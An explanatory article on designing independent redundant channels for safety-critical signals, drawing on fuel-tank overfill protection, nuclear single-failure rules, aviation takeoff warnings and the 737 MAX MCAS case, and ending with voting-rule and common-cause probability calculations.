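# Independent redundant channels for safety-critical signals in automated and AI systems

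## What a safety signal is and what makes two channels independent

A safety signal is a measurement, alarm or permission that a machine or person depends on to take a protective action. Examples include the smoke detector that sets off a bell, the temperature reading that shuts down a reactor, and the interlock that keeps people out of an accelerator tunnel while the beam is running. When losing such a signal could kill people, engineers often provide it more than once. Each copy is called a channel, and it includes everything needed to do its job, from the sensor through wiring, logic and power to the alarm or action. Redundancy means having more than one channel that can do the same protective job.

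Redundant channels add little protection if they fail together. Two smoke detectors that share a battery both stop working when it dies. Two channels are independent when the failure of one does not make the other more likely to fail. Nuclear regulators were drafting rules to ensure this independence in the 1960s, and the same problem arises at oil terminals, in cars and aircraft, and now with the signals that flag unsafe conditions for AI systems.

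### One alarm on one tank

A fuel tank has all the parts in a simple form. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, works through the example of a tank with walls 20 metres high, a capacity of 10,000 cubic metres and a filling rate of up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. A roof floats on the fuel inside and strikes a beam if the fuel reaches 19.5 metres, so the fuel must never get that high. The guidance sets the other levels by working backwards from that height, based on the time that people and valves need to stop the flow. Each metre of height holds roughly 500 cubic metres. An automatic shutdown takes two minutes, during which another 40 cubic metres raise the level by 8 centimetres.

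| Height of fuel | What should happen there | Time allowed to stop the flow |
|---|---|---|
| 19.02 m | Normal fill level: the control system and the operator end the delivery | 5 minutes |
| 19.22 m | High alarm: a horn and a lamp call the operator | 5 minutes |
| 19.42 m | High-high trip: the system shuts off the flow automatically | 2 minutes |
| 19.50 m | Overfill level: the floating roof strikes the structure above it | None |

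If the high alarm at 19.22 metres has its own float switch, rising fuel lifts the float, which opens an electrical contact. A cable carries the change to a logic card in the control room, and the card turns on the horn and the lamp. A power supply feeds the whole chain. The operator then has to notice the alarm, work out which tank it concerns, decide what to do and close a valve, perhaps by radioing a colleague who walks out and turns it by hand. HSE counts the operator and the valve as parts of the alarm, along with the sensor and the horn, and all of them must act before the process passes the point of no return.

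The chance that a channel does not work at the moment it is needed is its probability of failure on demand. In a chain where every part must work, small probabilities roughly add up:

PFD (channel) ≈ PFD (sensor) + PFD (logic) + PFD (final element)

The final element is the valve or pump that ends the danger. Suppose the probability of failure on demand is 0.01 for the sensor, 0.001 for the logic and 0.02 for the valve. The channel then fails on about 3 demands in 100, roughly the sum of the three, and a perfect logic card would barely change that. If the chain includes a person, human error is usually the largest part of the sum. For an ordinary alarm that an operator must answer, HSE allows a claimed failure probability no lower than 0.1, or one failure in ten demands, however good the hardware is.

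The alarm levels also depend on assumptions about how the site uses the tank. If a ship pumped in fuel at 2,400 cubic metres an hour, the level would rise 16 centimetres during the two-minute shutdown. That is twice the margin, so even a trip that worked perfectly would come too late. Engineers who build automated vehicles call the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as roads, weather and speeds, its operational design domain.

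### Control, protection and warning

This tank has three kinds of signal, all based on its fuel level. The gauge reading that ends a normal delivery is a control signal, because it is used to run the equipment. The high-high trip is a protection signal, which acts without waiting for a person. The high alarm is a warning signal, which has an effect only if a person responds. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes a similar separation between control and protection in the ATLAS experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. One system brings the detector into the states needed for taking data, and a dedicated, redundant system can override it and put the equipment into a safe state.

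Control signals are used every day, so their faults tend to show up in ordinary work, such as when a delivery stops short or the stock figures don't add up. A warning may not be needed for years. While the tank is safe, a working alarm and a broken one are both silent, so the operator cannot tell from the silence whether the alarm works. A broken alarm also doesn't stop anything else on the site. A failure that nobody notices until the channel is tested or needed is called a latent failure. Protection signals can have latent failures too, and HSE warns that overfill devices can lie dormant for many years and develop faults that only a test will reveal.

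Designers can make some of these failures trigger the alarm. In a fail-safe design, a fault or loss of power leads to the safe state. If current flows through the float switch while the fuel level is normal, a cut cable stops the current just as high fuel would, and sets off the alarm. This causes an occasional false alarm. The method works only for faults that break the circuit, and a float that jams in the low position leaves the current flowing. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010), first issued during the investigation of the 2005 Buncefield fire, concerned switches of this normally energised type. Each had a test lever, and if a technician failed to lock the lever back in position, the switch could fail in service even though it had appeared to work in the test.

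Software can fail in the same way as the jammed float. Koopman's *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014) gives the example of a program task that regularly computes the angle for a servo, a motor that turns a part to a commanded position. If the task stops running, the rest of the computer can carry on with the last computed angle, which looks just like a steady value even though it is frozen.

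### Adding a second sensor, one shared part at a time

Suppose the site adds a second float switch at the same height and lets either switch sound the horn. The number of channels that must agree before the system acts is called the voting rule, and here it is one out of two. In the cheapest version, both switches share a fitting on the tank roof, a power supply and a logic card, so the tank has two sensors but not yet two channels. Each row below removes one more shared part.

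| What the two sensors still share | What the second sensor newly covers | What can still silence both |
|---|---|---|
| Tank fitting, power supply, logic card, response | A leaking or jammed float, a corroded contact, damage to one cable | A blocked or bent fitting, a blown fuse, a failed card |
| Power supply, logic card, response | A blocked or bent fitting | A blown fuse, a failed card |
| Logic card, response | Loss of one power supply | A failed card or a frozen program |
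| Response: horn, operator and valve | Failure of one logic card | A dead horn, an absent operator, a stuck valve |
| No component | Failure of one horn, operator or valve | Fire, flood, a repeated maintenance error, a design fault in both |

A fail-safe switch alone does not protect the alarm against a power failure. Loss of power opens the circuit, but the horn needs power to sound.

The logic card is the easiest shared part to overlook, since a drawing may show two separate lines running into it. Koopman recounts a 1999 Siemens Automotive study of electronic throttles in which two redundant throttle signals passed through a single converter into the processor. The study identified that converter as a critical flaw. The shared part can also be a whole control system. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) reports an investigation of a unit that captured the petrol fumes released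 when tankers fill up. Its overfill protection and emergency shutdown both relied on its ordinary control system. When that system failed, it held the inlet and outlet valves open and disabled the overfill protection, and petrol flowed through the unit and out of the air stack.

In that case, one fault both created the danger and disabled the protection, which is the worst kind of sharing. The tank gauge could do the same. On many sites the high alarm is another output of the gauge, so a gauge stuck at 15 metres would let filling continue and keep the alarm silent. BS EN 61511, the industry standard that HSE quotes, therefore bars a protection system from using a control device whose failure would have both effects, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* calls for a federal rule requiring overfill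 prevention to be physically and electronically separate from the gauge.

Even with separate sensors, cards and supplies, the alarms still depend on the same operator. HSE treats an alarm as completely independent only if its sensor, annunciator (the horn and lamp), operator and final element all differ from those of every other layer of protection, and from whatever caused the problem. An alarm that doesn't meet this test gets no credit in a simple risk calculation. To claim any, the analyst has to model the shared parts in detail. The usual solution is to remove the operator from the second channel. For new tanks, the guidance shows a high-high sensor, separate from all other tank instruments, connected to its own logic and to a valve that closes if it loses power.

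Two channels that share no parts can still harm each other through a connection between them, as when a short circuit in one sends a damaging voltage into the other. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety glossary uses the term "functional isolation" for preventing such effects. It also defines a channel as ending where its output combines with the outputs of other channels. Whatever combines the outputs is shared by those channels, so the designer has to ask the same questions about it as about any other shared part.

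### The single-failure criterion

Nuclear engineers turned this part-by-part inspection into a formal test. A system meets the single-failure criterion if it can still do its job after any one failure and any further failures it causes. The analyst assumes that each component in turn has failed, traces the consequences and checks that the protection still works. The *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, issued by the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US nuclear regulator, count several failures that result from one occurrence as a single failure. A blown fuse that disables both float switches is therefore one failure, and the first four arrangements in the table all fail the test.

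Meeting the single failure criterion takes more than two good channels at installation. The Atomic Energy Commission also required that the system keep its minimum redundancy with a channel out of service, unless the designer could show that it would remain reliable enough. A pair of channels has no spare while a technician is testing one of them. Latent failures can also remove the spare. Basic and Vrbanic (2015), in *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion*, a study for the Canadian nuclear regulator, explain that the system must cope with a single failure on top of all the identifiable failures that no test can detect. If one of two float switches has already failed unnoticed, a fault in the other leaves the system with no working switch.

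The criterion does not cover common-cause failures well, in which one event or defect disables several channels at about the same time. Basic and Vrbanic give fire, flood and human intervention as examples. In practice the analyst works from a list of components, and no comparable list exists of everything that might happen to them. For example, a technician who sets both switches 30 centimetres too high on the same afternoon has not broken any component. One could argue that the criterion, read strictly, already includes a fire that burns both cables, because the fire is a single occurrence. The Atomic Energy Commission named "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters for which it had not yet developed specific requirements, but told applicants to consider them anyway.

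The criterion also contains no probabilities. Two unreliable channels can pass, and a single excellent one cannot.

### Faults that every copy carries

Random hardware faults, such as corroded contacts and cracked solder joints, will normally occur at different times in two separate switches. If each channel fails on one demand in a hundred and the two are independent, both fail on one demand in ten thousand.

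A design fault breaks that arithmetic because every copy has it from the start. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* entry, which reproduces an international standard on reliability, contrasts random failures with systematic ones, which are certain to happen once the right conditions arise. Suppose the maker sized the float for diesel. Petrol is lighter, so the float sits lower in it and the contact never opens. Both switches will fail the first time petrol passes the mark, and so would ten more of the same model. Engineers account for such shared failures with the beta factor, the fraction of one channel's failures that would also disable the other.

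Software does not wear out, so a defect in a program is a design fault, like the undersized float, and running the same program on two computers duplicates it. According to the IAEA, engineers usually quantify the reliability of hardware, but there is no generally recognised way to do so for software.

The main defence is diversity, which means using different physical principles, designs or suppliers for each channel so that the channels are less likely to fail together. On the tank, a radar sensor could replace one of the floats. The IAEA also counts having different design teams and measuring different quantities as forms of diversity. For example, a reactor trip can respond to both pressure and temperature. Diversity makes common-cause failure less likely but does not rule it out. If the float and the radar both take their settings from a drawing with the wrong tank height, both will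 give wrong readings.

Using different sensors also allows their readings to be checked against each other. HSE prefers sensors that give a continuous reading over simple switches, and suggests an alarm that sounds when the trip sensor and the gauge disagree. Such an alarm is a monitor, a component that watches another system and signals when that system or its surroundings become unsafe. It can catch a stuck gauge halfway through a delivery, before the level is high enough to trigger a float switch near the top of the tank. A monitor also needs to be independent of the system it watches. Koopman advises against having one software task both perform an action and check it, because a task that gets the action wrong will probably get the check wrong too.

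### The order of the work

The designer first chooses which signals need an independent channel, since few sites can afford to duplicate everything. The designer then decides how many channels to fit and how many must agree, weighing missed alarms against false ones. The next step is to separate the channels' sensors, signal paths and power supplies, because extra channels add little protection without that separation. Testing starts before the system enters service and continues for as long as it runs, because latent failures build up in unused equipment. The same steps apply to automated vehicles and AI systems, but choosing the signals is harder there because the designer has to find something measurable that can serve the same purpose as the fuel level.

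## Deciding which signals need an independent channel

Designers choose which signals to give a second channel by working back from the harm. They list the hazards, the protections against each hazard, and the signals each protection relies on. For each signal, they ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong or late. From the answers they set a reliability target, which often determines whether one channel is enough. The ILO Encyclopaedia likewise puts the analysis of hazards and risks before the required reliability for plant protection systems.

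### From hazards to signals

Aircraft makers call the first step a functional hazard assessment. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes it as a systematic examination of the aircraft's functions. Engineers do it early in a project and update it as the design develops. They start from a function, such as showing the pilots their airspeed, rather than the details of the equipment that will perform it. They consider malfunction as well as loss, because a blank airspeed display and one that reads 40 knots too high can lead to different accidents. They also look across systems, because one fault can remove several functions, and losing them together would be dangerous even when losing any one of them would be minor.

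A signal gets no protection if nobody lists it. US rules require large aircraft to have a warning that sounds when a crew starts a takeoff with the flaps or other controls wrongly set. The European rule also covered a parking brake left on. In *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Transport Airplane and Engine Issues* (1998), the FAA assigned experts to work on this difference, and they recommended adding the brake to the US rule. An aircraft with its brake on may, under some conditions, run out of runway before it reaches takeoff speed.

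In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), process engineers look for what could go wrong by applying guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late" to each flow, level or signal and working out the consequences. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, lists eleven such words. For a fuel tank with a gauge, a high alarm and an automatic trip, three questions cover most of what could go wrong.

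| Signal | If it is missing | If it is wrong | If it is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge reading that ends the delivery | The operator sees a blank display and can stop the delivery | A low reading lets filling continue | Fuel passes the normal fill level |
| High alarm | Nobody responds, and only the trip remains | A false alarm interrupts a delivery | The operator has less than the planned five minutes |
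| High-high trip | Fuel reaches the roof structure unless the operator has already acted | A false trip stops a delivery | The two-minute shutdown ends too late |

The gauge does most harm when it is wrong, because a false reading can start the overfill. The alarm's most harmful failure is not sounding, but that hurts nobody until something else lets the fuel rise. The designer therefore needs a second source to check any signal that can cause an accident on its own when it is wrong. When losing a signal only removes a protection, the designer can first ask how often anyone will need that protection.

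### Reliability targets in industry

For a protection that acts only when something has gone wrong, the target follows from two frequencies:

Allowed probability of failure on demand = tolerable accidents per year ÷ demands per year

Suppose the tank's ordinary controls let fuel rise too far once in ten years, and the company will accept an overfill once in 10,000 years. The alarm and the trip together must then fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. Industry sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The bands and risk reduction factors below come from Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*. The risk reduction factor is the number by which the protection divides the frequency of accidents.

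| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These figures suit functions that act only on demand, which in the low-demand case means no more than once a year, according to Pepperl+Fuchs. For a function that runs continuously, engineers use the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, because the function is needed all the time.

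The company can divide the required risk reduction between the alarm and the trip. If it claims a failure probability of 0.1 for the operator's alarm, the lowest HSE allows for an ordinary alarm, the trip's failure probability can be as high as 0.01, on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. The company can claim the 0.1 only if the alarm has a sensor separate from the gauge. If the alarm shares the gauge, the trip must reach 0.001 on its own.

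A SIL is a numerical reliability target for the whole protective function, and one good channel can sometimes meet it. The nuclear single-failure criterion requires redundancy but sets no numerical target. Aviation uses both kinds of requirement, with redundancy required depending on how severe the outcome of a failure would be.

### Failure classes in aviation

The FAA classifies each failure condition by its effect on the aircraft, the crew and the people on board. The class determines the condition's highest acceptable average probability per flight hour.

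| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, or work that makes the crew less efficient | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too burdened to work reliably, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
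| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

Failures with no effect on safety have no probability limit. For a catastrophic condition, the manufacturer must meet a probability limit and also show that no single failure can cause the condition. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. For example, if two sensors could ice up together, the loss of both counts as a single failure.

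The rule against single failures applies only to catastrophic failure conditions. For a major condition, a manufacturer may use a system without redundancy if analysis shows that its failures are rare enough. Reclassifying a condition from catastrophic to major raises the permitted probability ten-thousandfold and can remove the need for a second channel. The classification is a judgement made before the detailed probability analysis, so an error in it affects every later step.

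Warnings are hard to classify because they don't directly affect the aircraft. The FAA's current guidance classifies the loss of a failure indication as major unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. If a system failure would be catastrophic without its indication, the probability of both failing together must meet the limit of 1 in 1 billion. The FAA was more lenient before it reconsidered the takeoff warning.

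### How the FAA reclassified the takeoff warning

An airliner normally needs its flaps and slats, the movable panels on the rear and front edges of the wings, to lift off safely at takeoff speed. Pilots set them while working through a checklist. A warning sounds if they start the takeoff roll with the flaps, slats, spoilers, speed brakes or pitch trim in an unsafe position. The FAA has required this warning in new designs since 1978, as a backup to the checklist in case an interruption or delay disrupts the routine. Large jets with earlier designs generally already had one.

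The FAA's *Takeoff Configuration Warning Systems* (1993), advisory circular 25.703-1, describes the agency's earlier policy on these alerts. The FAA did not regard the failure of a takeoff warning as unsafe in itself, because it does not weaken the wings or make the aircraft harder to fly. It put takeoff warnings in the same low-criticality category as warnings of stalls, excessive speed, nearby ground and windshear. Manufacturers could generally show that these systems failed no more than about once in 1,000 flight hours, a rate that did not include how often a crew would need the warning. Most systems had a single channel with limited self-monitoring, so mechanics or crews had to find hidden faults.

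The FAA rejected this reasoning for takeoff warnings because it covered only the failure of the horn. If the crew has also left the flaps retracted, the two errors together can destroy the aircraft. The agency therefore told manufacturers to design and maintain the warning to the standard for a major failure condition, which cuts the acceptable failure rate by a factor of about 100. The analysis must cover everything from the remote sensors to the horn. If the warning shares parts with other alerts, those parts must meet the strictest standard that any of the alerts requires.

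A false or late warning creates a different danger. Near V1, the highest speed at which the crew can still begin to stop safely, a false alarm could make the pilots abandon a good takeoff and run off the runway. The FAA therefore wanted false warnings to be improbable too, and allowed designers to suppress the warning at high speed. A second channel that could sound the horn on its own would reduce the risk of a missed warning but add another source of false alarms.

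### What the 1988 review found

The circular grew out of an FAA review that followed the 1987 Northwest Airlines crash at Detroit. Spain's air accident commission, CIAIAC, summarises the review in *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft*, its report on the 2008 Spanair crash at Madrid. There, another crew took off with the flaps retracted and no warning sounded.

The reviewers found that in most aircraft of the time, a crew would not notice a fault in the takeoff warning. No rule or recommendation called for a check before flight. With few exceptions, airlines could not dispatch an aircraft with a warning they knew to be broken, but this restriction could do little about faults that nobody had noticed.

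The FAA reviewers described in the CIAIAC report also concluded that every system they examined would meet the reliability requirements of the day if operators carried out the manufacturers' recommended checks. This is limited evidence of reliability, because the FAA then classed these warnings as non-essential and most of the designs had not needed a reliability study for their original certification. Newer electronic systems had duplicate circuits and checked themselves, which improved safety, but manufacturers told the reviewers that airlines had wanted these features for longer maintenance intervals and easier dispatch from remote airports.

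The FAA team recommended testing the warning before each flight, adding a light to show when it had no power, and eliminating nuisance warnings while taxiing on fewer engines. It also wanted the warning to meet the standard for "essential" equipment. Manufacturers could meet that standard through redundancy, more monitoring, more frequent maintenance, or some combination. Neither the review nor the 1993 circular required a second channel. For designers today, the case supports a stricter target for the warning but leaves open whether duplication is the best way to meet it.

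### Multiplying two small probabilities

A calculation with assumed figures shows why a single-channel warning once looked good enough. Suppose a crew begins 1 takeoff in 100,000 with an unsafe setting, and the warning fails on 1 demand in 1,000. If the two events are independent:

P(unwarned unsafe takeoff) = 1/100,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000,000

An airline group making 10 million takeoffs a year would expect one such event in ten years. Some of those aircraft would survive, but if every one crashed, the risk would be ten times the guideline for a catastrophic condition. This comparison treats the flight as one hour long, as the FAA does when it converts a risk confined to one phase of flight into an hourly figure. With a warning that fails on 1 demand in 100,000, the risk falls to 1 in 10 billion per takeoff, which meets the guideline.

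The calculation requires a failure probability per demand, whereas the old policy used a failure rate per flight hour. The two can differ widely when a fault is hidden. If the warning fails once per 1,000 flight hours and is checked every ten hours, it is not working for about five hours in every thousand on average. It is therefore missing on roughly 1 takeoff in 200, and unwarned unsafe takeoffs rise to 1 in 20 million.

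The more serious weakness is the assumption of independence. The general formula is:

P(both) = P(unsafe setting) × P(warning fails, given an unsafe setting)

Suppose one sensor supplies the flap position to both the cockpit display and the takeoff warning. If it sticks at the takeoff setting, the display shows the flaps set for takeoff even when they are not, and the warning stays silent. If this fault causes 1 in 100 unsafe settings, the warning fails in about 11 of every 1,000 unsafe settings instead of 1, and the chance of taking off with an unsafe setting and no warning rises from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 9 million. Making the rest of the warning system a hundred times more reliable would reduce that chance only to about 1 in 10 million. Giving the warning its own flap sensor would reduce it far more.

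People can also link the two events. An interrupted crew may skip both the part of the checklist that sets the flaps and the part that tests the warning. The test would not have prevented the fault, but skipping it leaves an existing fault undiscovered on the flight that needs the warning. No reliable figure for this exists, and the FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. The 1 in 100,000 above can illustrate the logic, but a manufacturer could not use it to prove that a design is safe.

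For equipment failures, the FAA does multiply probabilities. Its *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since September 2024, requires manufacturers to limit the chance of catastrophe from two failures when either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The agency acknowledged that earlier rules did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with a hidden failure that would lead to disaster if one more occurred. In the FAA's example, a hidden failure is present no more than 1/1,000 of the time, so the second failure may occur no more than about once in a million flight hours. Multiplying the two gives a chance of 1 in 1 billion per flight hour.

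### The Boeing 737 MAX

A failed takeoff warning can lead to harm only if there is also a second error. On the Boeing 737 MAX, one wrong signal for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, could start the dangerous event itself. A vane on each side of the nose measured this angle.

Boeing had fitted the MAX with larger engines that tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. To counter this, it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that turned the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a high angle-of-attack reading from one sensor was enough to activate MCAS when the flaps were in and the autopilot was off. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but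 if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

Boeing classed unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", even when the system moved the tail as far as it could. It based this classification on the assumption that pilots would notice the turning trim wheel, the heavier controls or the change in flight path, correct the trim at once, and switch off the electric trim if the movement continued. These assumptions agreed with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. Because the hazard was classed as "major", the ban on single failures for catastrophic conditions did not apply, and a design with one sensor could pass.

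Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, but the NTSB found that engineers had moved the tail as MCAS would have without simulating the false sensor reading behind the movement. In a real aircraft, that reading would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and trigger alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. A single fault would therefore give the crew several problems at once, instead of the one tested in the simulator.

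That happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, when the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right throughout the flight. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. It happened again on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, when the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right, and 157 people died. The crew of the previous Lion Air flight had the same fault and landed safely after switching off the electric trim, but they also took longer to respond than Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that the crews' responses on all three flights did not match the assumptions behind the classification.

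In effect, Boeing had counted the pilots as the second channel. But the faulty sensor both moved the tail and set off other alerts that made the pilots less likely to respond in time. A slow response was much more likely with this fault than in the simulator, so relying on the simulator result was the same mistake as multiplying the two takeoff probabilities without checking for a shared cause.

Other investigators also traced the problem to the safety analysis. According to Indonesia's final report, in findings that AirInsight reproduces, Boeing treated the loss of one angle-of-attack signal and an erroneous signal as independent events. It judged the combination to be beyond extremely improbable, which satisfied the requirements for the system that supplies air data. MCAS used the same data, but one bad signal was enough to make it malfunction, so an analysis that was adequate for the air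 data system did not cover MCAS. According to The Independent, the report said that "a fail-safe design concept and redundant system should have been necessary" for MCAS.

Late design changes made the original classification harder to defend. Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds during development, and in 2016 it repeated the simulator assessment and kept the classification. According to Bellamy (2019), an international panel of aviation authorities later found that the certification work had not adequately evaluated the worst cases of angle-of-attack failure. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a specialist blog post, argues for a "hazardous" classification. On earlier Boeing aircraft, pulling back on the column stopped a runaway tail. On the MAX it did not stop MCAS, so the pilot also had to use the trim switches within the same three seconds. A hazardous classification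 would still have allowed a single sensor, but its limit of 1 in 10 million per flight hour would have been very hard to meet with one exposed vane.

### What changed after the crashes

The FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor first among seven safety issues to resolve before the MAX could fly again. The others included repeated MCAS commands, how much control MCAS had over the tail, and the message pilots see when the two sensors disagree. The correction was largely to use both sensors, which were already on the aircraft. Boeing's revised software compares them and disables MCAS if their readings differ too much. It also lets MCAS act only once for each high-angle event, and limits the movement so that pilots can overcome it with the control column.

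A board of experts reviewing the fixes also asked Boeing to check its part-by-part list of failures from the top down, starting from dangerous outcomes, to make sure that it had not missed combinations of trim and spoiler failures (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). NTSB (2019) recommended that when Boeing's assessments assume a prompt response from the pilots, they take account of every alert that a fault would produce. The FAA's current guidance tells manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise an indication and can reasonably be expected to act in time. If not, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

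If two sensors disagree, comparing them shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. Switching MCAS off is an acceptable response to a disagreement because the pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A function that has to keep working after a sensor fails also needs a way to decide which reading to trust.

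## Choosing how many channels to fit and how to combine them

Once a signal needs more than one channel, the designer has to choose how many to fit and how many must agree before the system acts. A protection system can fail to act when there is danger, or act when there is none. Some voting rules reduce missed dangers but cause more false alarms, and others do the opposite.

### Four voting rules

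Suppose the designer of the fuel tank's automatic trip can fit one, two or three channels, each of which either signals a shutdown or does not. With a single channel (one out of one), the delivery stops whenever that channel signals a shutdown. If the channel is dead, nothing stops the delivery.

With two channels, the designer can let either one stop the delivery (one out of two) or require both to agree (two out of two). If either can act alone, the trip still works when one channel is dead, but a false signal from either channel stops the delivery. If both must agree, one false signal does not stop the delivery, but one dead channel disables the trip. With three channels, the designer can require any two to agree (two out of three), and the trip then tolerates one dead channel or one false signal.

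The choice depends on the consequences of each error. A false trip at the tank delays a delivery, while a missed trip can cause a fire, so one out of two suits the tank well. Boeing's revised software for MCAS, where an unwanted activation is the greater danger, works much like two out of two. Two out of three suits systems in which both errors are expensive or dangerous.

### The formulas for independent channels

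Let p be the probability that one channel misses a demand, and assume that the channels fail independently. A one-out-of-two system misses only if both channels miss:

P(miss, one out of two) = p × p = p²

A two-out-of-two system works only if both channels work, which has a probability of (1 − p)²:

P(miss, two out of two) = 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

A two-out-of-three system misses if at least two channels miss. There are three possible pairs, and each has a probability of p²(1 − p) of missing while the remaining channel works. All three miss with probability p³:

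P(miss, two out of three) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

The same reasoning applies to false alarms. Let q be the probability that a channel falsely signals a shutdown during a delivery, and assume that the signal lasts until the delivery ends. A one-out-of-two system trips falsely if either channel gives a false signal (2q − q²), a two-out-of-two system only if both do (q²), and a two-out-of-three system if at least two do (3q² − 2q³). The figures below assume that each channel misses 1 demand in 100 and gives a false signal in 1 delivery in 100.

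| Voting rule | Probability of missing a demand | Probability of a false trip per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| One out of one | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One out of two | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Two out of two | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Two out of three | 0.000298 | 0.000298 |

At a site with 200 deliveries a year, a single channel would cause about two false trips a year, a one-out-of-two system about four, and a two-out-of-three system about one every 17 years. The two-out-of-three system would miss only about 1 in 3,400 real demands, though that is three times as many as one out of two. Adding a second channel and requiring both to agree makes the protection less likely to work, because two out of two misses nearly twice as many demands as a single channel.

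For any rule that needs k out of n channels to agree, the system misses when at least n − k + 1 channels miss. The general formula adds up the probabilities of all those cases:

P(miss) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from n − k + 1 to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j channels from n. With two out of four, for example, three channels must miss, and the probability falls to about 0.000004.

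Repairs can unintentionally change the voting rule. Suppose a technician takes one of three channels out of service and leaves its output at "no shutdown". Both remaining channels must now agree to trigger a shutdown, so the system is two out of two and misses 1 demand in 50. If the technician sets the output to "shutdown" instead, either remaining channel can complete the vote, so the system behaves as one out of two, with few missed demands but more false trips. The designer should decide in advance which rule will apply during repairs.

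### What common causes do to the figures

All of these figures assume that channels fail independently, but real channels rarely do so completely. The usual correction is the beta factor. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) describes this model, in which a share β of each channel's failures comes from causes that also disable the other channels, and the remaining 1 − β is independent.

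P(miss, one out of two) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

P(miss, two out of three) ≈ βp + 3[(1 − β)p]² − 2[(1 − β)p]³

If β is 5% and p is still 0.01, the shared part βp is 0.0005. The independent part of each channel's failure probability is 0.0095, and its square is about 0.00009. The pair therefore misses about 0.00059 of demands, nearly six times as many as two independent channels would, and the shared part accounts for about 85% of those misses.

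| Voting rule | Miss probability, independent channels | Miss probability, beta of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One out of one | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One out of two | 0.0001 | 0.00059 |
| Two out of three | 0.000298 | 0.00077 |
| One out of three | 0.000001 | 0.00050 |
| Two out of four | 0.000004 | 0.00050 |

Without common causes, going from one out of two to one out of three would make the system a hundred times less likely to miss a demand. With a beta of 5%, it reduces the probability of a miss by only about 15%. No number of identical channels can bring that probability below βp, so redundancy can improve on a single channel by a factor of at most 1/β, or 20 in this case. Halving beta would reduce the pair's probability of missing a demand to about 0.00035, which is lower than any number of extra channels could achieve with beta still at 5%. Designers reduce beta mainly by separating channels physically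 and building them differently.

Common causes also produce false trips. If 5% of false signals affect both channels through a common cause, a two-out-of-two system trips falsely in about 0.00059 of deliveries, compared with 0.0001 if the channels were independent.

The model makes the deliberately crude assumption that a common cause disables every channel. A real one might disable only two out of three, which would still defeat a two-out-of-three system, and there are three possible pairs. If each pair had a 5% beta and common causes always disabled exactly two channels, the shared part would triple and the system would miss about 0.0017 of demands. PDS, the Norwegian method that Hauge and colleagues use, includes correction factors for this reason.

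Designers should include any shared part they can identify in the calculation as a component with its own failure probability, rather than account for it through beta. Hauge and colleagues describe several emergency shutdown valves that closed too slowly during a fire. This looked like a typical common-cause failure until investigators found that one hydraulic unit powered all the valves, and that a recent overhaul had probably left air in its lines.

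### Where beta values come from

Designers seldom have enough failure data of their own to measure beta, so they usually estimate it from a checklist. According to a literature review by Punnekkat at Mälardalen University, the beta-factor model became the usual choice because IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, includes it. The standard's checklist has about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as separation, diversity, training and environmental control. A table converts the resulting score into a beta of 1% to 10% for sensors and valves or 0.5% to 5% for logic. An earlier method, published by Humphreys in 1987, used expert weightings of eight factors and could give a beta from 0.01% to 30%.

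These checklists make designers think about the right things, but the numbers they produce are rough. Hauge and colleagues point out that a designer usually has to improve several answers before the IEC 61508 beta changes. For example, a designer could separate two channels more widely and get the same beta.

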